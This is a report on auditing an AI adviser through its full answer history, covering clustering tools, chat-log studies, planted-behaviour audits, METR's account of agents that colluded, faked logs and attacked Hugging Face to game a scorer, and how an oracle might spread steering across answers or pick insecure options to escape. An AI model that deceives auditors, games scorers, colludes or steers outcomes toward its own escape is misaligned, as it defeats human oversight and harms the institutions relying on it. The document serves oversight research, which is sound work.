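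## Reading the whole record with human and AI reviewers

A chart can track only what somebody has thought to score, and none of the evaluations behind OpenAI's April 2025 decision scored sycophancy. People who read the answers themselves may notice a pattern that nobody had named, but the length of the record makes this difficult. If the transport ministry's oracle writes 500 words per answer, its 1,000 answers a year come to half a million words, or about 35 hours of reading. One official could read that in a week, but by Friday they would probably have forgotten how the answers they read on Monday described a supplier. When an oracle serves every ministry, or the public, nobody can read the whole record.

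### Summaries of summaries

The usual solution is to have language models read first.

1. A model summarises each exchange by answering a fixed question about it, such as what the user wanted.
2. Software groups the summaries that have similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, then arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. A person looks through the headings, opens the unusual ones and reads the original exchanges.

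*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of that name, which the AI developer Anthropic built on this plan. Clio turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

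Clio has found harm that no single conversation showed. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

Clio could catch those accounts because they all did nearly the same thing. The ministry's three crucial recommendations were about staffing, a contract and an inspection schedule, so a system that groups by topic would file them under three headings. If the auditor changed the question in step 1 to "Does this answer leave the ministry less able to check its suppliers?", the system would group them together, but the auditor would have to guess what was wrong before writing that question.

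The method can also reveal what a check of one answer at a time misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations. The two mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they didn't, the researchers found categories that the classifiers often missed, such as translations of sexually explicit text.

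Later systems keep the same design. *Urania* (2025) describes one that produces about 4,000 low-level summaries and arranges them under about 70 headings, with Google's Gemini models suggesting the names. The system adds differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that leaving out any one contribution to the data would barely change the chance of any given output. That protects users, but a report that barely depends on any one exchange can't show an auditor something that happened only once. In ordinary use Clio has a similar limit, since it discards clusters from too few accounts. For safety investigations Anthropic turns this rule off and lets a small number of staff trace results back to accounts, and an auditor of an oracle would need that kind of access.

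### Letting a model propose the differences

Suppose an auditor suspects that the oracle changed over the summer but doesn't know how. A language model can suggest possible differences, and a statistical test can then check them on answers the model has not seen.

1. The auditor splits the year's answers into two halves of 500 and sets 400 from each half aside.
2. A language model reads the remaining 100 from each half and lists ways in which they differ. It phrases each as a yes-or-no question about a single answer, such as "Does it recommend postponing a check?"
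3. A second reader, human or AI, answers these questions for the 800 held-out answers without knowing which half each came from.
4. The auditor tests whether "yes" is more common in one half than in the other.

The held-out answers matter because a model can always find something that distinguishes one pile of 100 texts from another, but only a real difference is likely to reappear in fresh text. The auditor also needs a stricter threshold when testing more questions. If the model proposes 20 questions, each needs a significance level of $0.05/20 = 0.0025$ to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%. Suppose 30% of the held-out answers from the first half recommend postponing a check, and 42% from the second half do. Chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,500 cases, so the difference passes. A rise from 30% to 36% would not pass, because chance would produce it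 about 7% of the time.

The fastest monitor in Zhou and colleagues' restaurant-review experiment worked in a similar way. The same procedure could compare answers about one supplier with answers about its rivals, or live answers with those of a reset copy. It doesn't show why the answers differ, and a change in the ministry's questions would also produce a difference. It also detects only differences visible in individual answers. It should detect a general habit of weakening oversight, but it would miss three well-chosen recommendations among 1,000.

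### Delusion and dependence in real chat logs

Two studies from 2026 show what researchers can learn from real records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

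The researchers first read samples from every log and three logs in full. They drafted 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, then narrowed these to 28. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, applied the codes to each message, with the three preceding messages as context. To check the model, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. Its agreement with the human majority was 0.57 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. This was close to the 0.61 among the human coders.

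The model found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, although this correlation can't show which caused which.

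These rates describe 19 people who came forward or whose families did, with no comparison group. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion and warn that their codes can't distinguish delusional users from others. Some codes were also unreliable. The model's agreement with people on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was only 0.08. Two researchers checked all 133 messages that the model had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed 82. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged such thoughts, 33.3% and 17%.

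Reviewing messages one at a time would have caught many of the worst replies. Any competent reviewer would reject a chatbot's claim to be conscious, and a random sample of ten from all the chatbots' messages would have included at least one such claim about 90% of the time. The model that coded the messages was itself close to this kind of reviewer, since it saw only four messages at a time. But the most common kinds of flattery look harmless in a single message. Chatbots summarised what the user had just said in 36.3% of their messages, which is ordinary politeness if done once but not if repeated thousands of times. One participant started by asking for fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. A reviewer who saw only the early requests would have had no reason to object.

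The second study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covered ordinary users. It used Clio to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The models then summarised and clustered their findings.

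Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three severe problems, at 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. The rate of moderate or severe problems of any kind was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% in software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. This is probably an underestimate, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report what they did next. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more thumbs-up ratings than average, so low ratings would not have identified these conversations.

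Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is weak evidence of agreement, because on a four-level scale a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening model also missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered.

Single-message review can catch some of these problems but miss others. A reply that confirms a user's belief in a government plot is bad enough to fail on its own, but taking over someone's decisions can be harder to spot. In one cluster, users asked Claude 50 to 100 times in a conversation what to write to a romantic interest, and sent its drafts with little or no change. Each draft could be a good answer, and the dependence appears only in the repetition. Sharma and colleagues' definition of severe cases reflects this, since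 it requires a user to hand over many decisions in several areas of life.

The same gap appears across conversations because the researchers, for privacy reasons, judged each one separately. Someone who opened a new conversation for every decision could depend on Claude completely and still look like a mild case each time.

Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that even the full record may not be enough to identify harm. Most audits put prepared questions to a system that has no memory of the user. But many harms depend on the user's history with the system and on how the user comes to see that history. Cha's example is a person who at first enjoys recommendations for food from their own culture, and later comes to feel stereotyped by them. The log might look the same before and after the change, so the auditor would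 have to ask the person. The argument fits the ministry fairly well, because its record doesn't show which answers officials relied on.

### How well AI auditors find planted behaviours

In the chat-log studies, nobody knew how many cases the reviewers had missed. Researchers can measure this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Some, such as flattery, appeared in many replies. Others were subtle or conditional, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to train the model to conceal it, which produced 56 models.

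The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with extra tools, and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
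| Conversation and replies whose opening words the auditor's side chose | 51.6% |
| Conversation and messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Conversation and the model's continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a second model wrote a wide range of prompts for the auditor. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary conversation. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings helped on some models but did worse than the best of those three.

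The auditor's success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had also been penalised for confessing. No tool raised the success rate on the hardest models more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary conversation. Nobody knows which kind a real model with a hidden aim would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

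The auditor reliably found behaviours that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion, but often missed those that depend on a particular topic or listener. In one set of models, it identified scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone, and in 15 of 16 when it could also choose the opening words of the model's replies. It rarely discovered favouritism towards Anthropic staff unless it could see the model write messages as a user. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to test.

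One behavior the auditor missed is directly relevant to drift. A model had learned to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The auditor had access to summaries that plainly described the rising enthusiasm, but mistook it for sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger auditor would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier, similar exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

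An auditor with only an answer history can't ask follow-up questions. But the record may cover situations that an auditor would never think to create. If a few of the people in the record worked for Anthropic, comparing feedback by employer would expose the favouritism without any clever prompting.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

The largest published attempt to reconstruct coordinated AI behaviour from records is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated agents, which are AI systems that can run programs and take other actions as well as answer questions. In July 2026 OpenAI gave many agents ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared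 store of software packages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board. The agents had begun their messages with "zz", which let the researchers separate 1.2 million entries from about 19 million others. They recovered more than 70,000 messages and files from those entries, then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. The transcripts recorded only start and end times, so the researchers had to estimate when each action took place.

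This tracing showed that the agents were more organised than a reader of any one transcript could easily have realised. They were looking for a general way to trick the program that scored the test, usually because their own tasks were impossible. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these shared projects and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

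To check how complete its evidence was, METR also took 100 random messages and looked for the actions that had written them. It estimated from this that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had faked some log entries to show a different command from the one that had run. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments. By definition an oracle can't tamper with its own log, but its operator can, so the ministry should keep its own copy.

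The case shows that investigators can reconstruct a complicated plot after the fact, but these agents left a lot of evidence. They wrote openly about what they were doing, gave themselves names, assigned work to one another and marked their messages with the same two letters. A search for that marker found most of the relevant transcripts. An oracle that steers a ministry by choosing among acceptable answers sends no such messages, and no search term finds its choices. The investigation was also expensive, using about $400,000 worth of model access by METR's estimate, or roughly $300 per transcript.

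### What summaries and reviewers miss

Every layer of summary drops something, and harmful combinations are especially easy to miss because an auditor needs all the parts. Suppose the revealing detail in each of the ministry's three recommendations has an 80% chance of surviving each of two layers of summary. Each detail then reaches the person at the top 64% of the time, but all three reach them only 26% of the time. Reading a few originals doesn't make up for this. An official who read 100 of the 1,000 answers at random would have about one chance in 1,000 of seeing all three recommendations.

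Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even serious ones, and can't prove that a pattern is absent. Summaries can also be wrong. Sharma and colleagues noticed that some cluster descriptions did not quite match the conversations they described. If each summary links to its original exchange, a reviewer can at least check a suspicion quickly. If a model can read the whole record at once, the auditor doesn't need summaries.

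Reviewers also tend to find what they expect. The summaries in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment came from test conversations largely about sabotage. Auditors that read them asked the model about a third as many questions as auditors without them, and half of the auditors with summaries asked about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. As a group, the auditors with summaries missed behaviours they would otherwise have found, and so did slightly worse than those without. Moore and colleagues sensibly read logs before settling on their codes, but they were looking for delusion and other harm to mental health, and might well have overlooked a chatbot that steadily recommended one brand of medicine.

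The ministry could test its reviewers by inserting known combinations into copies of its record and counting how many they find. If they found only 6 of 20, the ministry would have reason not to put much trust in a clean report from them. Even finding all 20 would show only that they can recognise combinations like the ones their colleagues invented.

AI reviewers may also think like the system under review. METR had to delegate much of its reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, under an innocent-sounding description. The analyst's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst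 to review the case, the second analyst replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

METR saw no sign that its analysts were lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, the kind of error that a test on held-out text can catch. The investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read the material in the time available.

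A reviewer can excuse an oracle without colluding with it. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. If the ministry's AI reviewer comes from the same developer as its oracle, it may think a slanted recommendation is well judged. A reviewer from another developer helps only if its preferences differ, and the models in Trabelsi and colleagues' study shared a bias about AI salaries. Human reviewers are a useful check, particularly people the oracle's recommendations could hurt, such as the losing bidder for a contract.

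### When a model suspects a test

Despite these weaknesses, the record is worth reading alongside controlled tests of the oracle, because a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. Suspicion doesn't prove that a model would behave differently in real use, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence.

A real answer history is useful because the oracle gave those answers while doing its job. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, any steering should be in its answers to questions it took to be real. An oracle that always suspects a test might always behave well, which would be fine for the ministry. A dangerous oracle can tell tests from real questions, and the record of its real work is then the best evidence available.

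The record would ideally include the oracle's written reasoning, which might reveal why it chose one acceptable answer over another. But auditors should not count on the reasoning to show this. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. The technical paper behind that report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. An oracle could also reach a recommendation without writing down the deciding reason.

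The two kinds of evidence work best together. When reviewers find a suspicious run of answers, they can ask a saved copy of the oracle the same questions with the bidders' names swapped. Because the questions come from real work, the copy is less likely to detect a test than it would be with invented ones. It may still detect one from clues such as an old date or a contract that the ministry has already awarded.

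## How fast the combinations multiply

A reviewer would have to examine every combination of the transport ministry's 1,000 answers from the year to be certain of finding all the harmful ones. The table shows how many combinations there are and how long they would take to review at one minute each, without a break. The last column shows the cost at about a twentieth of a cent per combination, which is what Anthropic paid per conversation to run Clio.

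| Answers in the combination | Number of combinations | Time at one minute each | Cost at Clio's price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 499,500 | 347 days | $240 |
| 3 | 166 million | 316 years | $81,000 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 79,000 years | $20 million |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 16 million years | $4 billion |
| Any number | $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$ | | |

These figures count each combination of answers once, whatever the order. The record shows the order in which the answers came, so an auditor only has to read each combination in that order. Order matters to someone who wants to know which series of answers *could* do harm, because three answers can come in six orders and five in 120.

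These prices are rough, because a model would have to read several answers for each combination and think harder than Clio does. Still, a government could probably afford to have a machine check every triple in one ministry's year. It probably couldn't afford to check every set of five, or every triple among the 100,000 questions that several ministries ask in total. Those questions contain about 167 trillion triples, which would cost $81 billion to check.

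### What more computing buys

Computing gets cheaper every year, so auditors may wonder whether they can wait. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates for Epoch AI how much work the world's AI chips could do in running agents. A Russian report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the details. The 4.6-fold growth is from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The estimate assumes that a model already holds 262,000 tokens of text in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. This is a reasonable stand-in for an audit, because 262,000 tokens would hold roughly 400 of the ministry's answers.

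The number of sets of $k$ answers grows roughly as $n^k$, where $n$ is the length of the history. If capacity grows by a factor $c$, an exhaustive search can therefore cover a history longer by a factor of $c^{1/k}$:

$$4.6^{1/3} \approx 1.66, \qquad 4.6^{1/5} \approx 1.36.$$

A year's 4.6-fold growth lets the auditor check every triple in a history 66% longer, or every set of five in a history 36% longer. Each new answer doubles the work of checking every subset, so for that search the same growth adds only $\log_2 4.6$, or about two answers, and the ministry asks that many questions in half a day.

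Growth will probably slow, too. According to the Russian report, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the growth of the whole stock. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026) reports that the raw computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the yearly gain would be 36% for triples and 20% for sets of five.

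Auditors and oracles run on the same chips. If people used the extra capacity of better chips to ask 4.6 times as many questions, the number of triples would be about 97 times as large and the number of sets of five about 2,060 times as large. Waiting for better hardware only helps an auditor if the answer history grows more slowly than the hardware improves.

### Correcting for trillions of hypotheses

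An exhaustive audit requires stronger evidence, more computing and repeated observations. The need for stronger evidence is the easiest of these to meet, although statisticians usually raise it first because someone who tests trillions of combinations will find many that look suspicious by chance.

As with the fifty drift charts, an auditor who tests $N$ hypotheses can keep the overall risk of a false alarm the same by adding $\ln N$ nats to the threshold. There are about eight trillion sets of five, so $\ln N$ is about 30, which raises the threshold from 4.6 nats to 34.3. If each relevant observation yields 0.020 nats, as it does for an oracle that tilts an even choice to 60%, the auditor needs about 1,700 observations, only about seven and a half times the 230 needed to test one hypothesis.

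The correction is too large to overcome only when the auditor allows every subset as a possible pattern. Then the correction, $\ln N$, is 693 nats, which equals the most evidence that 1,000 choices between two equally likely answers can supply ($1{,}000 \times \ln 2$).

### Searching for a joint pattern

The computing required is much greater. Suppose an oracle tosses a coin for each of its first two answers, then picks the third so that the number of labelled answers among the three is always even. It gives each labelled answer half the time, and any two of the answers look like independent coin tosses. Only someone who examines all three together can see that the first two determine the third.

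Computer scientists study this kind of pattern under the name of $k$-wise independence. Write a history as a string of $n$ bits, one for each choice between two acceptable answers. A process that produces such strings is $k$-wise independent if any $k$ of the bits, taken alone, behave like fair coin tosses. The oracle above is 2-wise independent but not 3-wise independent. Alon, Andoni and colleagues (2007), in *Testing k-wise and Almost k-wise Independence*, tested the property by measuring the bias of each set $T$ of at most $k$ bits:

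$$\text{bias}(T) = \Pr[\text{even number of 1s in } T] - \Pr[\text{odd number of 1s in } T].$$

The process is $k$-wise independent exactly when all these biases are zero. The tester estimates each bias from independent samples and passes the process if all the estimates are small enough.

Each sample is a complete history. The tester needs about $n^k/\delta^2$ histories and $n^{2k}/\delta^2$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, to tell a $k$-wise independent process from one at a distance of at least $\delta$ from every $k$-wise independent process. (The distance between two processes is the largest difference in the probability of any event under them.) For triples among 1,000 answers, with $\delta = 0.1$, that is 100 billion histories. Alon and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least about $n^{(k-1)/2}/\delta$ histories, which is 10,000 in this case.

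O'Donnell and Zhao (2018), in *On closeness to k-wise uniformity*, removed the logarithmic factors from the upper bound and explained that testing is difficult because many biases, each far too small to notice, can together put a process a long way from $k$-wise independence. If no bias exceeds $\varepsilon$, the distance is at most $e^k n^{k/2}\varepsilon$, and for even $k$ this is the best possible bound apart from a factor that depends on $k$. For pairs among 1,000 answers, the tester must therefore measure biases of about one in 10,000 to rule out a distance of 0.1. They also found a test that needs fewer histories if the auditor knows that a neutral oracle would choose completely at random. The number needed is then about $n^{k/2}/\delta^2$, or about three million in the triples example.

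An auditor who only wants to catch sizeable biases needs far fewer histories, because the number needed then grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The obstacle is computing time. The best method Alon and colleagues could offer was to try every set. They also showed that when $k$ is about $\log n$, a polynomial-time test would disprove a plausible conjecture about how hard it is to find a hidden clique, a group of points in a random network that are all linked to one another.

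Sparse parity with noise, a related problem, clearly shows the gap between the data and the computing needed. Suppose a copy of the oracle answers a panel of 1,000 questions each week, with answers that vary at random, and also says whether to inspect a contractor. It recommends an inspection when an even number of five particular panel answers are labelled, but it does the opposite 10% of the time. Each week provides about 0.37 nats of evidence for the correct set of five, so about 93 weeks are enough, on average, to identify it among the 8.25 trillion possible sets.

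The auditor still has to find the set. Without the 10% of exceptions, the auditor could do this easily by solving a system of linear equations. Because of the exceptions, the obvious method is to try every set. Each check takes only a little arithmetic and no human reading. A computer that checked a billion sets a second would take just over two hours to try all the sets of five, but about eight million years to try all the sets of ten.

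*Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* (Valiant, 2012) gives a faster method. To find a hidden set of ten, one version lists every set of five and records, for each week, whether it contains an even or odd number of labelled answers. Both halves of the hidden set are on this list. When the auditor combines one half's record with the inspection decisions, the result matches the other half's record far more often than chance would predict. The auditor therefore has to find one correlated pair of records in a very long list. The method adds records together in bundles, compares the bundles using fast matrix multiplication, and searches inside only the bundles that stand out.

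A variant of this takes fewer than $n^{0.8k}$ steps, apart from a factor that depends on the noise, compared with about $n^k$ for brute force. Searching for ten answers is then roughly as hard as a brute-force search for eight, which would still take the same computer about 760 years.

Later work has not changed this picture much. *An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (2018) matches the best running times with a simpler method. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (December 2025) still names Valiant's algorithm as the fastest and repeats the conjecture that the exponent must grow in proportion to $k$. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) shows that an auditor who has no inspection decisions, and only wants to know which $k$ answers shape the distribution, faces a problem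 at least as hard, up to a factor that depends on $k$ and the noise. Quantum computers might help somewhat. *A List of Complexity Bounds for Property Testing by Quantum Sample-to-Query Lifting* (2025) cites a quantum test of $k$-wise independence that needs about $n^{k/2}/\delta$ queries, but the test has to query the process that produces the histories, so a written record would not be enough.

Parity is a worst case, because someone who knows four of the five answers still can't predict the decision any better than chance. Most real harm is probably not like this. Any two of the ministry's three fateful recommendations already look a little worrying together. An auditor could check all the pairs, keep the 1,000 most worrying, and try adding each remaining answer to each of them. That takes about 1.5 million checks instead of 166 million. An oracle that knew about this shortcut might prefer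 combinations that look harmless until the last answer is added, but it's unclear how many serious harms work that way.

### A combination that happens only once

These methods all need many samples, but the ministry has only one year of history. It decided whether to keep its modelling team only once, in March. A single occurrence is not enough to estimate how often the oracle gives a particular set of three answers.

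The evidence in that one occurrence is also far too weak, and faster computers would not strengthen it. The three recommendations can yield odds of 8 to 1, or 2.1 nats, but an auditor who searches all triples needs 23.5 nats. If every question has a labelled answer and the oracle is neutral, about 21 million triples will consist entirely of labelled answers, including the ministry's three.

A bias is easier to detect if the pattern recurs. Suppose the ministry considers outsourcing 40 services in a year and faces the same three choices each time: whether to buy the work in, which bidder to pick, and how often to inspect. A neutral oracle would recommend the option with weaker oversight in all three choices for about five of the services. If the ministry's oracle does so for 12, the evidence favours a rate of 30% over 12.5% by 4.3 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 70.

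Someone has to decide that a cleaning contract and a traffic-modelling contract are instances of one pattern. If the auditor tried a million ways of defining the pattern, the correction would be $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8 nats. At the same rates, it would then take about 170 services to reach the required total. One ministry outsources fewer than that in a year, but a whole government might outsource that many.

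Auditors can also create repetition by having copies of the oracle answer the year's questions again. The copies must keep their memory from one question to the next, because resetting them before every question would remove any coordination between answers that depends on memory. Auditors also have to write new questions along the way to fit what each copy has advised so far.

### Do harmful combinations have few parts?

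The best reply to this counting is that nobody needs to check sets of ten, because harm usually comes from a few interacting parts. There is evidence for a similar claim about software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data to find how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two.

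They compared the results with earlier studies. Of 109 recalls of medical devices, 97% involved flaws that testers could have found by trying all pairs of settings, and the most complex needed four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Across all the software they reviewed, failures needed at most four to six conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, has since extended the finding, and its *Our Research Program* gives the maximum as six variables across thousands of failure reports.

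If each failure depends on only a few settings, testers can use a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any $t$ settings appears at least once. Three settings with two values each, A and B, give eight possible tests, but four of them, AAA, ABB, BAB and BBA, include every combination of values for every pair. These four would miss a fault that occurs only when all three settings are B. Each of the four contains an even number of Bs, and the oracle that controls its third answer uses the same pattern.

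The number of tests saved grows quickly with the size of the system. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 settings of ten values each, which has $10^{20}$ possible configurations. There are 48,450,000 ways to choose four settings and give each a value, but each test covers 4,845 of them. In the ideal case 10,000 tests would cover them all, and in practice about 20,000 might. To cover every pair of values instead, one tool produces a set of 180 tests.

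The same idea works surprisingly well for 1,000 choices between two answers. Any five of them have 32 possible outcomes, and a random history misses a given outcome with probability $31/32$. After $N$ random histories, the expected number of outcomes still missing is

$$8.25 \times 10^{12} \times 32 \times \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{N},$$

which falls below 1 when $N$ reaches about 1,050. So about 1,050 made-up years could contain every possible outcome of every set of five answers.

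A covering array saves work only because a program's failures are usually visible. The tester can check thousands of combinations at once by running the program and seeing whether it crashes. The ministry's real year already contains one outcome for each of the 8.25 trillion sets of five, but reading the answer history doesn't make the harmful set stand out. To use a covering array, the auditor would need a simulation that showed how the ministry fared under each set of answers, because nobody can rerun the ministry itself.

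Kuhn and colleagues also warn that their method may work less well for software whose failures depend on sequences of events, and an answer history is a sequence of events. The failure data may also make the method look slightly better than it is. Only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices gave enough information to count the conditions, and a fault that needs a dozen conditions is both less likely to occur and harder to diagnose. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says there is no guarantee of finding every defect, although several studies found that covering combinations of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing did.

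The biggest difference is that a programmer who makes a mistake isn't trying to hide it from someone who tests all pairs. An oracle with an aim could learn that auditors check triples and spread its steering over six answers.

A plan with more parts is more likely to fail. If officials follow each recommendation 70% of the time, all three parts of a plan succeed 34% of the time, and all ten parts of a longer plan less than 3%. The oracle could get around this with a plan that needs only six of its ten parts, which would work about 85% of the time. There would then be 210 harmful sets of six instead of one, but they would be among more than a quadrillion possible sets. So the few-parts reply is fairly convincing for harm that nobody intended, but much less so for an oracle that knows how people audit it.

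Some harm has hundreds of parts, such as an adviser's habit of agreeing a little too readily. Counts and drift charts suit this kind of harm because each part adds to the same total. Harm with an intermediate number of parts is harder to detect. Suppose 20 answers out of 1,000 together cause harm, and the oracle gives the harmful version of all 20. A neutral oracle would have given about ten of them anyway, so the count rises by only about ten, while counts in ordinary histories vary by about 16. Searching for the combination directly would involve about $3 \times 10^{41}$ possible sets of 20.

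### Narrowing the search

Auditors can avoid most combinations by looking only at answers that have something in common. Suppose the ministry's 1,000 answers fall into equal groups.

| What the answers share | Groups | Triples to check | What the search leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | 20 topics of 50 answers | 392,000 | Combinations that cross topics |
| Reader | 40 officials with 25 answers each | 92,000 | Harm spread over several officials |
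| Decision | 125 decisions with 8 answers each | 7,000 | Harm that builds up across decisions |

Grouping by topic is easiest because software can do it from the text alone. It works well for finding contradictions and one-sided advice on a single subject. But it would put the ministry's three recommendations in different groups, as Clio's clusters would.

Grouping answers by reader makes sense if the worry is that the oracle is influencing a particular person, as in the chat logs of people who came to believe delusions. In an institution, it may hide the worst problems. If the heads of staffing, procurement and inspections each received one of the three recommendations, none of them would see all three together, and neither would an auditor who reviewed one official's answers at a time.

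Grouping by decision saves the most. Each decision has only eight answers behind it, so the auditor can check every subset, not just the triples. At a minute each, the 32,000 subsets would take one person about three months. However, the ministry has to keep a separate record of which answers influenced which decision. The search also works only if the harm lies within one decision, but the ministry made three, each reasonable given the advice behind it.

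An auditor who used all three groupings would check at most 491,000 triples, or about 0.3% of the total. If the oracle knew the groupings, it could confine its steering to the other 99.7%, so the auditor should vary them and keep some of them secret. Even then, the auditor might miss the connection between the ministry's three recommendations, which is their effect on the ministry's ability to check a supplier. An auditor can group answers by effect only after deciding which effects to look for.

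## Knowing which combinations matter

Reviewers can read every line of a harmful plan and still approve it if they don't know which line matters. A participant in an online debate about using an untrusted AI safely gave an example. A laboratory asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database for the results. MongoDB and PostgreSQL are both reasonable choices, but in the example MongoDB has weaker default security. The oracle is trying to escape, so it picks MongoDB. As a precaution, the laboratory asks for the plan dozens of times. Every version names MongoDB and gives true reasons for it, such as its flexibility, so the reviewers approve the plan. Once the plan is running, intruders find the poorly protected database and copy the oracle.

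The debate began with a proposal to use random constraints that would leave an untrusted AI only a few acceptable answers. The participant who wrote the example argued that even one bit of choice could be too much. Another replied that the oracle in the story has far more than one bit, because it also picks which detail to control.

Some arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose a plan contains 200 two-way choices, half of all acceptable plans use the weaker database, and the constraints leave two acceptable plans at random. Both plans use the weaker database a quarter of the time, and neither does another quarter of the time. The oracle can choose between the databases only in the remaining half, so if it always picks the weaker one, that database appears 75% of the time instead of 50%. The oracle would need 201 plans to choose from, or about 7.7 bits, to be able to change any one of the 200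 details in a finished plan.

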